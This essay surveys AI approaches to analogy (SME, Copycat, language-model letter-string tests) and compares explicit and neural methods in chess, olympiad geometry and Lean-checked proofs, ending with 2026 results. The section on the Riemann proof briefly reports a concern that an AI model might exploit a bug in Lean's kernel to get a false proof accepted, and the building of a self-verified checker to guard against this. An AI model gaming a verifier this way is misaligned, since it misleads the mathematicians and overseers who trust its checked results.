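The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who called a 2001 essay "Analogy as the Core of Cognition", holds that even recognising an unfamiliar object as a chair means seeing its likeness to earlier chairs. A sceptic can object that a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs would then reason by analogy too, so the test would exclude almost nothing. In *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) take a narrower view, treating analogy as one important process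 that works alongside others, such as memory and perception. They find Hofstadter's idea that analogy is a form of perception attractive as a metaphor but "too vague to be useful as a technical proposal".

### Matching the solar system to the atom

The best-known symbolic theory of analogy is structure mapping, which finds an analogy by matching the relations in one situation to those in another. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) illustrates it with the arithmetic analogy 3:6::2:4, which works because the second number in each pair is twice the first. The analogy works just as well if 2:4 is changed to 200:400, even though 3 has less in common with 200 than with 2.

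According to Gentner's theory, people making an analogy ignore attributes, which describe a single object, such as the sun's yellow colour. They try to keep relations between objects, and they favour relations that belong to a connected system. Statements about causes often hold such a system together because they link other statements. Gentner calls this preference systematicity. It explains why, when people follow the physicist Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than a planet but not the fact that it is hotter. Only the difference in mass helps explain why the planet goes round the sun.

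Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a program called SME. For Rutherford's analogy they gave it two short descriptions in a formal language. The main statements were:

| Solar system | Atom |
|---|---|
| The sun's mass is greater than the planet's | The nucleus's mass is greater than the electron's |
| The sun attracts the planet | The nucleus attracts the electron |
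| The planet revolves around the sun | The electron revolves around the nucleus |
| The sun's temperature is greater than the planet's | (nothing) |
| The mass difference and the attraction together cause the revolving | (nothing) |

SME first pairs statements that use the same relation, such as "attracts" with "attracts", and then pairs the objects that play the same part in them. Some of these pairings conflict. For example, the atom's only "greater than" statement could match either the one about mass or the one about temperature. SME therefore combines the pairings into the largest consistent sets, in which each item has at most one partner and two statements can match only if their parts match too.

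It then scores each set. One rule gives a pairing 0.5 of support if both statements use the same relation, and another passes 80% of a pairing's support down to the pairings of its parts. Suppose that one pairing has 0.5 of its own and lies beneath another that also has 0.5. It receives a further 0.4, and the program combines the two amounts as 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7. The score of a set is the sum over its pairings, so a match with many layers of shared structure beats a collection of isolated facts. SME found three interpretations of Rutherford's analogy:

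| The sun corresponds to | What the match relies on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The nucleus | Mass matches mass, and the attraction and the revolving match too | 6.03 |
| The nucleus | The difference in temperature matches the difference in mass | 4.04 |
| The electron | The sun's mass matches the electron's | 1.87 |

Finally, SME looks for statements about the solar system that connect to the matched part but have no counterpart in the atom. In the best interpretation, it finds the statement about what causes the planet to revolve around the sun. It replaces the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, which produces the hypothesis that the difference in mass and the attraction together cause the electron to revolve around the nucleus.

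The program has no built-in preference for mass. Falkenhainer and colleagues note that if the solar system were the model for a home heating system, the temperatures would matter and the ranking would reverse. The inference is also not a valid deduction. Gentner and Forbus (2025) call such results "candidate inferences" because even a good analogy can suggest something false. For example, physicists once reasoned that light waves must travel through a medium because other waves do, so they proposed the ether, which doesn't exist.

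### Copycat and the end of the alphabet

SME's descriptions stay fixed while it compares them. Hofstadter and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote Copycat to show how a program could change its description of a problem while solving it. In *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, Mitchell defines analogy-making as perceiving different things as the same at some abstract level. Copycat does this with short strings of letters.

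One of its problems is this: if abc changes to abd, what should xyz change to? Copycat has many small procedures that each look for one kind of pattern, and it chooses among them partly at random. A typical route to its most interesting answer runs as follows:

1. The procedures notice that b follows a and c follows b, so they describe abc as a run of successors. They describe xyz in the same way.
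2. They describe the change from abc to abd as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor", and they match c with z because both are rightmost.
3. The rule fails, because Copycat's alphabet stops at z.
4. The failure raises a number called the temperature, which makes later choices more random. Copycat breaks up parts of its old description.
5. It now notices that a is the first letter of the alphabet and z the last, and matches them. That reverses the direction of the comparison, so c matches x, "rightmost" becomes "leftmost" and "successor" becomes "predecessor".
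6. The rule is now "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", which gives wyz.

The letters stay the same, but Copycat ends up representing xyz as a sequence descending from z instead of ascending from x. On other runs it gives a cruder answer, such as xyd, which follows the rule "replace the rightmost letter by d".

Hofstadter calls the replacement of one concept by a related one "slippage". In Copycat, a network called the Slipnet lists the concepts that can replace each other, with a number for how easily each replacement happens. Another number, conceptual depth, makes some concepts harder to replace than others. Copycat's designers chose all these numbers by hand.

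### Who does the hard part

Before SME started, somebody had already done much of the hard part of Rutherford's analogy. They had picked a few relevant facts out of everything known about the sun and the atom, used the same word, "attracts", for gravity and for the pull between electric charges, and told SME that the electron revolves around the nucleus. *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* (Chalmers, French and Hofstadter, 1992) made this objection to SME and to BACON, the program that rediscovered Kepler's law from a table that already had the right columns. It argued that no system can separate making sense of a situation from comparing it with another, even in principle, and predicted that "hand-coded, rigid representations" would be a dead end.

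An experiment by Falkenhainer and colleagues shows how much the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) depends on the names given to relations. They used SME to compare water flowing between two containers with heat flowing from hot coffee to an ice cube. With its usual rules for judging overall similarity, SME made 14 pairings and found three interpretations, the best of which correctly matched pressure with temperature. When they let any relation match any other, regardless of name, SME made 74 pairings and found 26 interpretations, four of which tied for first place. Two of the four matched temperature with the width of the containers instead of the pressure in them. The shared structure still ruled out most of the nonsensical matches, but without shared names SME could no longer single out the correct interpretation.

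Forbus and colleagues replied that the objection also applies to Copycat. It too starts from a written description, not an image of letters, and it would not notice that b and p have similar shapes. Its flexibility depends on the hand-set Slipnet, so it can make only the kinds of replacement that its designers foresaw. It also could not recall earlier problems or learn from solved ones. Marshall (1999), a student of Hofstadter's, later addressed part of that complaint with Metacat, an extension of Copycat that remembers its answers and compares them.

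Forbus and colleagues accepted that some of SME's descriptions contain labels such as "heat" with very little knowledge behind them. But they denied that a separate matching program has to depend on ready-made descriptions, and their main example was PHINEAS, which Brian Falkenhainer built around SME. PHINEAS had no theory of heat. It received a description of a hot brick cooling in cold water while the water warmed, and searched its stored examples for similar behaviour. It found a case of liquid flowing between two containers until their pressures were equal. SME matched pressure with temperature and carried over the explanation, which gave PHINEAS a theory that something flows at a rate that depends on the difference in temperature.

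The new theory had a gap, because nothing in the description of the brick corresponded to the pipe. SME put in a placeholder, and PHINEAS worked out what could fill it from its general knowledge that an immersed object touches the liquid. PHINEAS then simulated the new theory to check that it accounted for the observations. This is close to what people want from analogy. The example involved 88 relations, compared with 15 in one of Copycat's standard problems. However, PHINEAS received its observations in a formal language that suited its theories, and its makers already understood heat.

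Both sides accept that comparison can change how people describe what they see. In one experiment that Forbus and colleagues cite, people said an ambiguous drawing of a creature's hand had three prongs when they compared it with a three-pronged hand, and four when they compared it with a four-pronged one. Forbus and colleagues think separate programs for matching and describing could produce this effect by taking turns, with the describer using the matcher's results to select what to look for next. They note that breathing and circulation also depend on each other, but biologists still learn a great deal by studying them separately.

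Experiments could decide between these views. Researchers could give a matcher descriptions that another program had produced before anyone chose the analogies. If the matcher did well, the claim that description and comparison are inseparable would be wrong for those problems. If it did well only when it could get new descriptions during the comparison, Forbus and colleagues would be right that the two processes can alternate. Chalmers and colleagues would have the better case if both arrangements failed and a program that fully mixed the processes succeeded. A little evidence of this kind already exists. In one comparison of water flow and heat flow, SME produced fewer false interpretations with descriptions from a physics simulator than with many hand-written ones.

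The corresponding test for Copycat is to try it on a new subject. Forbus and colleagues suggest asking whether, if abc changes to abd, "Mercury, Venus, Earth" should change to "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter." SME could match alphabetical order with distance from the sun if someone had described both as "greater than" relations. Copycat could do so only if its designers had already linked the two orderings. If Copycat's methods worked on many such subjects without new hand-set numbers, that would be good evidence for Hofstadter's approach.

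### A symbolic program on Raven's matrices

Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test without words. Most of its problems show a grid of shapes with the last one missing, and the person must find the pattern and choose the missing shape from a set of answers. *Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning* (Lovett and Forbus, 2017) describes a symbolic program for the standard version that uses SME to make the comparisons.

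The researchers redrew the problems as separate shapes in PowerPoint and loaded them into CogSketch, a program that interprets sketches. CogSketch worked out the descriptions, including which shapes were inside or beside others. The program then compared the images in each row to find what changed, compared the changes across rows, and looked for the answer that gave the bottom row the same pattern. When two images failed to match, it described them differently and compared them again. The program therefore revises its descriptions during a comparison, as Chalmers and colleagues wanted, but it alternates between separate parts to do so.

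The program solved 56 of the 60 problems, a better score than 75% of Americans get, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI System Scores Better Than 75% Of Americans In Visual Intelligence Test*. The problems that were hard for the program were also hard for people. *A Structure-Mapping Model of Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Lovett, Forbus and Usher, 2010) had reported the same for an earlier version. This suggests that the program solves problems as people do in some respects and did not just find a trick for passing the test.

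This is the strongest of these results for explicit methods, because nobody wrote the descriptions by hand. But clean drawings made of separate shapes are much easier to interpret than photographs, and the researchers built the system with this kind of puzzle in mind. About a quarter of American adults would do at least as well. The score also doesn't show that such puzzles require written relations, since a program in *Reasoning on the Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices Test with Iconic Visual Representations* worked directly on images and reached the 75th percentile on a harder version of the test.

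### Language models and altered alphabets

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 four kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings like Copycat's and a version of Raven's matrices that used digits in place of shapes. GPT-3 matched or beat people in most settings without special training for these tasks, and GPT-4 did even better in early tests. Many researchers had expected neural networks, which have no built-in rule that each item must have only one partner, to be bad at analogy. Because the matrices used digits, GPT-3, like SME, received a description from which people had already removed the visual part of the problem.

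GPT-3 might have seen many similar letter puzzles in its training data. *Response* (2023) therefore used an invented alphabet and changes of two letters instead of one. People still did well on these variations, but GPT-3 failed even simple ones.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested the idea more systematically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave people and language models problems using the ordinary alphabet, alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and an alphabet of symbols. If b and u swap places, for example, part of the alphabet runs r, s, t, b, v. When a problem calls for replacing the last letter with the next one, rst should then become rsb, but a solver that relies on the familiar order will answer rsu. For the letter alphabets, each accuracy figure was based on 420 or 490 answers, depending on problem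 difficulty.

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Lewis and Mitchell's tests, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much less accurate on altered alphabets, while people did about as well as before. Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models for the letter before or after a given one in the altered alphabet. This check helps to interpret wrong answers, since a model that cannot find the next letter may fail for reasons unrelated to analogy.

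Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that these problems also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code to count, it came close to human accuracy on altered alphabets. This is good evidence against the claim that the model had only memorised puzzles. But GPT-4 with a program that counts for it is a hybrid system, so the result also shows that a small explicit procedure can fix what had looked like a failure of reasoning.

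Other tests from that period support Lewis and Mitchell. In *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), children and adults who solved letter-string problems in the ordinary alphabet also solved them easily with Greek letters and a list of symbols, but the language models did not. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reviews two more results. On SCAR, a set of more than 400 scientific analogies with tempting wrong answers, GPT-4 and related models often chose answers that did not fit the analogy's structure. In a study of problems such as "dog is to puppy as cow is to what?", language models were about as accurate as children aged 7 to 12, but largely because they chose words associated with the third term. The right answer, "calf", often appears near "cow", so giving it is weak evidence that a model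 matched the relations.

These results concern models that are several generations old. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* compares how well different language models do on alphabet problems, but does not assume that success on them establishes a general ability to reason by analogy. *ARCANA* (Chen and Wang, 2026) presents a harder test, in which solvers must take an idea from a real object or physical process and apply it to a pattern of coloured squares. Language models did distinctly worse than people. To improve the models' performance, Chen and Wang propose a method that borrows Hofstadter's idea of slippage and prompts the model to examine its own reasoning. Scores on the ARC puzzles, which use similar grids, rose from very low to high within about a year, so we can infer little about how long a gap in October 2026 will last.

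### What passing the test would now show

The success of neural networks makes analogy a poorer test for symbolic AI in one respect. When only people could solve letter-string and matrix problems, a symbolic program that solved them seemed to have acquired something essential to intelligence. Now symbolic programs and neural networks can both solve them, as can most adults, so another symbolic program that passes would hardly change the odds that explicit logic can surpass people. The networks' success also weakens the argument that a machine must store relations as written statements to reason with them. Webb and colleagues think networks may form something like such relations during training, but that would not make them systems built on explicit logic.

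A more demanding test would use material that nobody had prepared for it, such as laboratory reports or ordinary photographs, so that the system had to decide which facts mattered. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026) offers a partial solution, in which a language model describes stories in more abstract terms and structure mapping compares the descriptions. A person no longer has to encode the stories, but a neural network now does what Chalmers and colleagues considered the hard part. A purely symbolic system would have to do that part with readable rules.

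It would also have to search its memory for the other half of the analogy, preferably in a distant subject. People are bad at this. In research that Falkenhainer and colleagues describe, people read a story about a hawk who gives a hunter some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. One later story had the same plot but was about two countries and their computers, while another was about an eagle and a sportsman but had a different plot. Given sets of stories like these, people judged the stories with matching plots to be better analogies, but they were more likely to be reminded of the original by stories that only looked similar. SME's analogy rules also scored the story about the countries higher, by 22.4 to 16.8, while its rules for surface similarity scored the eagle story higher, by 7.7 to 6.4.

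A symbolic system might have an advantage over people here, because a computer can compare a new problem with everything in its memory, using the rules for deep similarity each time. If one comparison took a thousandth of a second, a million would take about 17 minutes. The obstacle is again description, since SME can recognise two explanations as alike only if they use the same or closely related terms. A million cases from different fields will not meet that condition unless the system can translate them into shared terms. PHINEAS avoided the problem by searching a small collection that its maker had indexed by type of behaviour.

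The last requirement is a useful conclusion that the system's makers did not already know. The theory of heat flow that PHINEAS worked out was new to the program but already familiar to physicists, so it does not meet this requirement. One success would not be enough. In the early 1960s, when other American officials compared Vietnam to Korea or to the appeasement of Hitler, George Ball compared it to the position of the French before their defeat in Indochina. Later events supported his comparison, but when many people offer analogies, one of them is likely to look right afterwards. A system would need a series of successes, with a record of the analogies that failed. Its makers should also run it without analogies, giving it the same knowledge and computing time, to see whether it needs them to reach the same conclusions.

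## Where explicit systems have beaten people, and what the neural parts add

Explicit systems have beaten the best people at a few hard tasks. In 1996 a theorem prover settled a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for 63 years, and in 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion. Neither used a neural network. Researchers have since built similar systems for chess and olympiad geometry, with and without neural networks, which helps show what the explicit and neural parts each contribute.

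### Three victories for explicit search

In 1933 the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". Under the first two, the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" make no difference. The third is

not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) = x

Boolean algebra obeys these equations, which is easy to check. Robbins could not prove the converse, that anything that obeys them must be a Boolean algebra, and neither could the logician Alfred Tarski and his students.

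William McCune's program EQP, written at Argonne National Laboratory, derived new equations by substitution. When part of one equation matched one side of another, EQP replaced that part with the other side. It gave priority to short equations, discarded very long ones, and treated expressions as identical if they differed only in the order of their terms. In October 1996, after about eight days of computing, it found a proof short enough for people to check. Steve Winker had simplified the problem in the 1980s by showing that it was enough to find two elements c and d for which not(c or d) = not c, and EQP proved that such elements always exist.

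The second case is a problem about colouring numbers. Some whole numbers form Pythagorean triples, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which 3² + 4² = 5². The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a prize for deciding whether someone could colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple was all one colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek answered this in 2016 with a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for a way to make a list of simple logical statements all true. Each triple gives two statements, which for 3, 4 and 5 are "at least one of these is red" and "at least one of these is blue".

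The solver makes a choice and follows its consequences. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. If 12 is also blue, 13 must be red, because 5² + 12² = 13². When the solver reaches a contradiction, it finds the choices that caused it and adds a statement that rules out that combination.

A valid colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are more than 10^2,355 ways to colour 7,825 numbers, so the solver could not try them one at a time. The researchers split the problem into about a million cases, and 800 processors finished them in two days. The proof took up almost 200 terabytes, too much for anyone to read, so a separate program checked it.

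Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in 1997, also depended on search. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored the position at the end of each line of play with a hand-written evaluation function, which combined about 8,000 features such as king safety. Strong players helped design the function and prepared the machine's opening moves.

Deep Blue used a method called alpha-beta search to reduce the number of positions it had to examine. Suppose your first candidate move leaves you a pawn ahead even after the best reply. If the first reply you consider to your second candidate wins your queen, you can reject that candidate without looking at any other replies. With 35 legal moves in each position, looking eight moves ahead (four by each side) means considering about 2.3 trillion final positions. Alpha-beta search can get the same answer from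 about 3 million if it examines the best moves first.

### Chess as a natural experiment

Deep Blue shows that a program built on explicit rules can play superhuman chess, but not how much a neural network would have improved its play. Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have developed since 2008, comes close to testing this. Its developers replaced its hand-written evaluation with a small neural network but kept the alpha-beta search.

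Chess programs have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating difference ÷ 400))

A draw counts as half a point. A player rated 100 points higher should score about 64%, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%.

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network that had learned from millions of positions the program had already evaluated by searching ahead. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that in 60,000 fast games against the old version, the new one won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of about 93 Elo points. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the version with the network examined only about half as many positions per second, so the gain came from evaluating positions better.

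At first the program still used the hand-written evaluation in some positions. The developers removed it in the summer of 2023, by which time it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish documentation quoted on the chess site Lichess. These are the main comparisons:

| Comparison | Rating gain | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 11, the last release without a network, against the version that lost to AlphaZero in 2017 | 150 | 70% |
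| First network against the hand-written evaluation, 2020 | 93 | 63% |
| Later networks against the hand-written evaluation, by 2023 | about 250 | 81% |
| Stockfish 16.1, the first release with no hand-written evaluation, against the release before it | up to 27 | 54% |

The last gain does not show that removing the hand-written evaluation helped, because Stockfish 16.1 also had an improved network.

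Stockfish was already superhuman before its developers added the network in 2020. In 2014, it played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked fifth in the world. Nakamura had help from an older chess program in two games and started with an extra pawn in the other two. Stockfish won each pair by 1½ to ½. The first row of the table shows that an explicit program could still improve a great deal without a network.

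The experiment also does not completely separate the two methods. Stockfish's first network learned from the results of the program's own search, so part of what it learned came from the hand-written evaluation it replaced. Later networks benefited from a collaboration with Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero that uses a larger network and examines far fewer positions than Stockfish. Stockfish has beaten Leela every time they have met in the final of the main computer championship since late 2020, so a small network with a great deal of explicit search has so far been the stronger combination.

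In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers trained a large neural network to choose chess moves without looking ahead, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games against people. But it had learned from billions of evaluations by Stockfish, a chess engine that uses explicit search, so its training still depended on search.

### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from rewards, argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He wrote that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but as computers get faster, methods that make better use of computation overtake those programs. Chess was a leading example. Sutton noted that many chess researchers were dismayed when Deep Blue won by massive search, because they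 had worked on programs that used human understanding of the game.

Sutton named learning and search as two methods that keep improving with more computation. People often cite his essay as an argument against symbolic AI, but defenders of symbolic AI object that search is itself symbolic. A chess program represents each position explicitly and applies written rules to find the legal moves, and Newell and Simon considered this kind of search central to intelligence. The objection holds for Deep Blue, EQP and the satisfiability solver, which all gained from faster computers.

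The essay is a much better argument against writing down what people know, as the Cyc project did. Stockfish fits this reading, though imperfectly. Its developers kept the search and removed the part that contained most of the program's human knowledge about chess. But the search still uses several hand-designed rules about which moves to examine less deeply, because the program wins more games with them in testing.

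### Olympiad geometry

The second comparison is in geometry, where explicit methods did much better than researchers first thought. The problems come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school students.

Many geometry proofs need a point or line that is not in the original diagram. Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Adding the midpoint D of BC splits the triangle into two triangles with matching sides, so the angles at B and C must be equal. The deduction is mechanical once D is added, but there is no limit to the number of points someone could add.

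Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry divides the work at this step between a symbolic engine and a language model (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*). The engine first derives everything it can from the diagram using geometric rules and simple algebra. If that does not prove the required result, the language model suggests a new point and the engine tries again. The two take turns until they find a proof or run out of time.

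The model learned this from the symbolic engine's deductions, without any human proofs. The researchers generated nearly a billion random diagrams, had the engine derive facts about them, and traced each fact back to the parts of the diagram needed to prove it. Any point that was used in the proof but did not appear in the statement of the fact became an example of a useful addition. This produced 100 million theorems, about 9 million of which needed such a point.

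Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards. The engine solved 14 alone, 18 with hand-written rules for adding points, and 25 with the network. The best earlier program, which used Wu Wen-Tsün's 1978 method for turning geometry into algebra, had solved 10.

A simple theorem shows the idea behind Wu's method. If A is at (−1, 0) and B is at (1, 0), a point C at (x, y) lies on the circle with diameter AB when x² + y² − 1 = 0. AC and BC are perpendicular when (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0, which multiplies out to the same equation, so the angle at C is always a right angle. For harder problems, the program divides the conclusion's polynomial by those of the assumptions. If the remainder is zero, the theorem is true, except perhaps in special cases such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line. The calculation doesn't show why the theorem is true.

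Three months after AlphaGeometry appeared, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* that different software for Wu's method solved 15 of the 30 problems, although they could translate only 26 into its format. It solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each. Together, this software and AlphaGeometry's engine solved 21 problems on an ordinary laptop, without the neural network. Wu's method solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had not.

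*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes HAGeo, a solver that uses no neural network to find its proofs. It calculates coordinates for the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It picks several such points at random, adds them to the diagram and runs a deduction engine that is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's. If this doesn't produce a proof, it makes another selection, up to 4,096 times.

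HAGeo solved 28 of the 30. When the researchers replaced its heuristics with random additions, it still solved 25. They also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs was wrong, because it assumed without proof that three points lay on a line. The results now look like this:

| System | Neural network | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, as first reported | No | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 |
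| Wu's method, other software | No | 15 |
| The engine with hand-written rules for adding points | No | 18 |
| Wu's method and the engine | No | 21 |
| Faster engine with random points | No | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25, or 24 without the faulty proof |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | Yes | 27 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Yes | 30 |

Sinha and colleagues report that the average silver medallist solved the equivalent of 22.9 of these problems and the average gold medallist 25.9. The comparison is approximate because people received partial credit and had to read the problems in ordinary language.

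The score for random points is the most revealing. On these problems, a faster engine with thousands of random guesses did about as well as the engine with a neural network. Trinh and colleagues had shown that adding their network solved 11 more problems than the engine alone, and 7 more than the engine with hand-written rules. It was natural to conclude from this that olympiad geometry needs something like learned intuition, but the earlier hand-written rules were a weak baseline, so the comparison made the network look more important than it was.

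HAGeo's heuristics could have been designed to suit 30 well-known problems, so its makers also tested it on 409 others, which were harder on average and had difficulty ratings from users of a mathematics website. With 2,048 attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 263, random additions solved 204, and AlphaGeometry solved 177 in roughly comparable conditions. Random additions solved only 218 with four times as many attempts, so the heuristics helped more than quadrupling the attempts. At the hardest level, HAGeo solved only 2 of 22 problems even with 8,192 attempts, and the other two methods solved none.

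Networks have also improved. AlphaGeometry2, which uses several language models, solved all 30. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describes a hybrid that solved 22 after training on 100,000 problems, a thousandth of the number used for AlphaGeometry. The evidence therefore shows only that explicit heuristics are good enough for problems of this difficulty, not that they are better than networks.

Every system in the table also worked on problems that people had already selected and translated. The 30 problems in AlphaGeometry's test set leave out types of geometry that the system's language could not express. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the first version solved 54% of all IMO geometry problems since 2000, compared with 83% of the selected set.

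### When a network proposes and Lean checks

Geometry is unusual because an engine can derive, in seconds, nearly everything that follows from a diagram. In most of mathematics, far too much follows to derive it all, so a program has to choose each step. In many recent systems, a neural network chooses the step and the proof checker Lean confirms that it is valid.

There is no largest prime number because, for any whole number n, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1 is larger than n, where n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. If that prime were n or less, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and so would divide their difference, 1, which no prime does. The difficult part of this proof is thinking of n! + 1. Lean does not supply it, but once someone does, Lean can check that the rest follows.

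AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, automates both suggesting proof steps and checking them. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that reads the current state of a proof, suggests several next steps and estimates how much work remains. A search program tries the most promising steps in Lean, which rejects invalid ones and shows what is left to prove.

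Lean also helped to train the network. Another language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm, because the network could still learn from a mistranslated problem. Lean checked the proofs, so people did not have to mark any answers, and the network learned from the steps that led to each accepted proof.

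At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the other two, which were about counting and arrangement. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and AlphaProof took two to three days on each problem it solved.

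AlphaProof's improvement during training is the best evidence of what its network contributed. Lean and the search method stayed the same while the network got better. By the end, the system solved about 30% of a set of past IMO problems with 300 steps of search per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. This differs from geometry, where extra guesses largely made up for the missing network. The likely reason is that a Lean proof can introduce any expression, and almost none of them help.

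Removing the checker had a smaller effect. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that two systems, one from Google and an experimental one from OpenAI, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO with proofs in ordinary language. Each solved five of the six problems without a formal checker. A network can therefore reason through a long proof without an explicit system to correct each step. People still had to mark the proofs, which is practical for six problems but not for thousands.

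A better experiment would give one network a set of unsolved research problems, with access to Lean in half of the runs, and have experts judge every answer. If the runs with Lean produced more correct proofs, that would show that explicit logic adds to the network's ability. If Lean only reduced the number of false claims, the system would be more trustworthy, which is still valuable, but not more intelligent.

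### The results of 2026

The most important result of this kind would be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no person or machine has yet found. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, after he found that the distribution of the prime numbers depends on where a certain function equals zero. He conjectured that all those places lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If he was right, the number of primes below any large number stays very close to the value given by a known formula.

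On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found, in his words, "working with Claude", a language model (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no version for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

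The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after four checks:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Lean's standard library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own computers.
- The theorem at the end of the code is that same statement. Two independent tools compared them.
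- Every step is valid, according to several checking programs written by different people.

The last check mattered more than it would have a year earlier. Lean accepts a proof only if a small central program, the kernel, approves it, so a mistake in the kernel could let a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such mistakes in 2026, and people began to worry that a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He therefore wrote a checker with a formal proof of its own reliability, and volunteers used it on Alpöge's code.

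Torres reports that on the day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician posted a conventional proof of the same hypothesis, a 940-page draft written by hand by Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Experts might argue for months about whether each problem in a written proof of that length was serious. The Lean proof had nearly 20,000 lines for every page of Masullo's, and after a day there was no serious doubt about it.

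But Lean did not find the proof or explain it. Alpöge guided Claude through months of work, so part of the credit for the Riemann proof belongs to a human expert. By contrast, most of the results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Mathematicians expect to spend years extracting ideas they can understand from the Riemann proof. Similarly, the 200-terabyte colouring proof from 2016 gives no simple reason why the limit is 7,825.

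Ten days later, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers. Their security depends on how hard it is to find certain points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the results and that Lean had checked the proofs. One paper describes a faster quantum attack on some of these problems, and the other three support the security of other kinds of lattice code.

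Lean could confirm that the attack works as the theorem states, but it checks only the formal statement it is given, so it could not show whether the attack endangered anyone. A panel of cryptographers had to compare the attack with the codes in use. Their report, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), concludes that the attack does not break the main American standards.

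### Who gets the credit

Advocates of hybrid systems think these successes vindicate symbolic methods. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) count AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof among the main achievements of the hybrid approach. They also include language models that run code, because code is symbolic, and complain that people credit the results to the network alone. They think combining networks with symbols is probably necessary for reliable general AI, but not sufficient.

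The opposing view is that the network supplies the intelligence and the symbols are a tool. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), Browning and LeCun agreed with Marcus that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but disagreed about whether designers have to build this ability in. They argued that a network can learn algebra as people do, and that a built-in symbolic module would force all reasoning through an unnecessary bottleneck. They added that researchers had worked on hybrids since the 1980s, and that these had not proved to be a "silver bullet".

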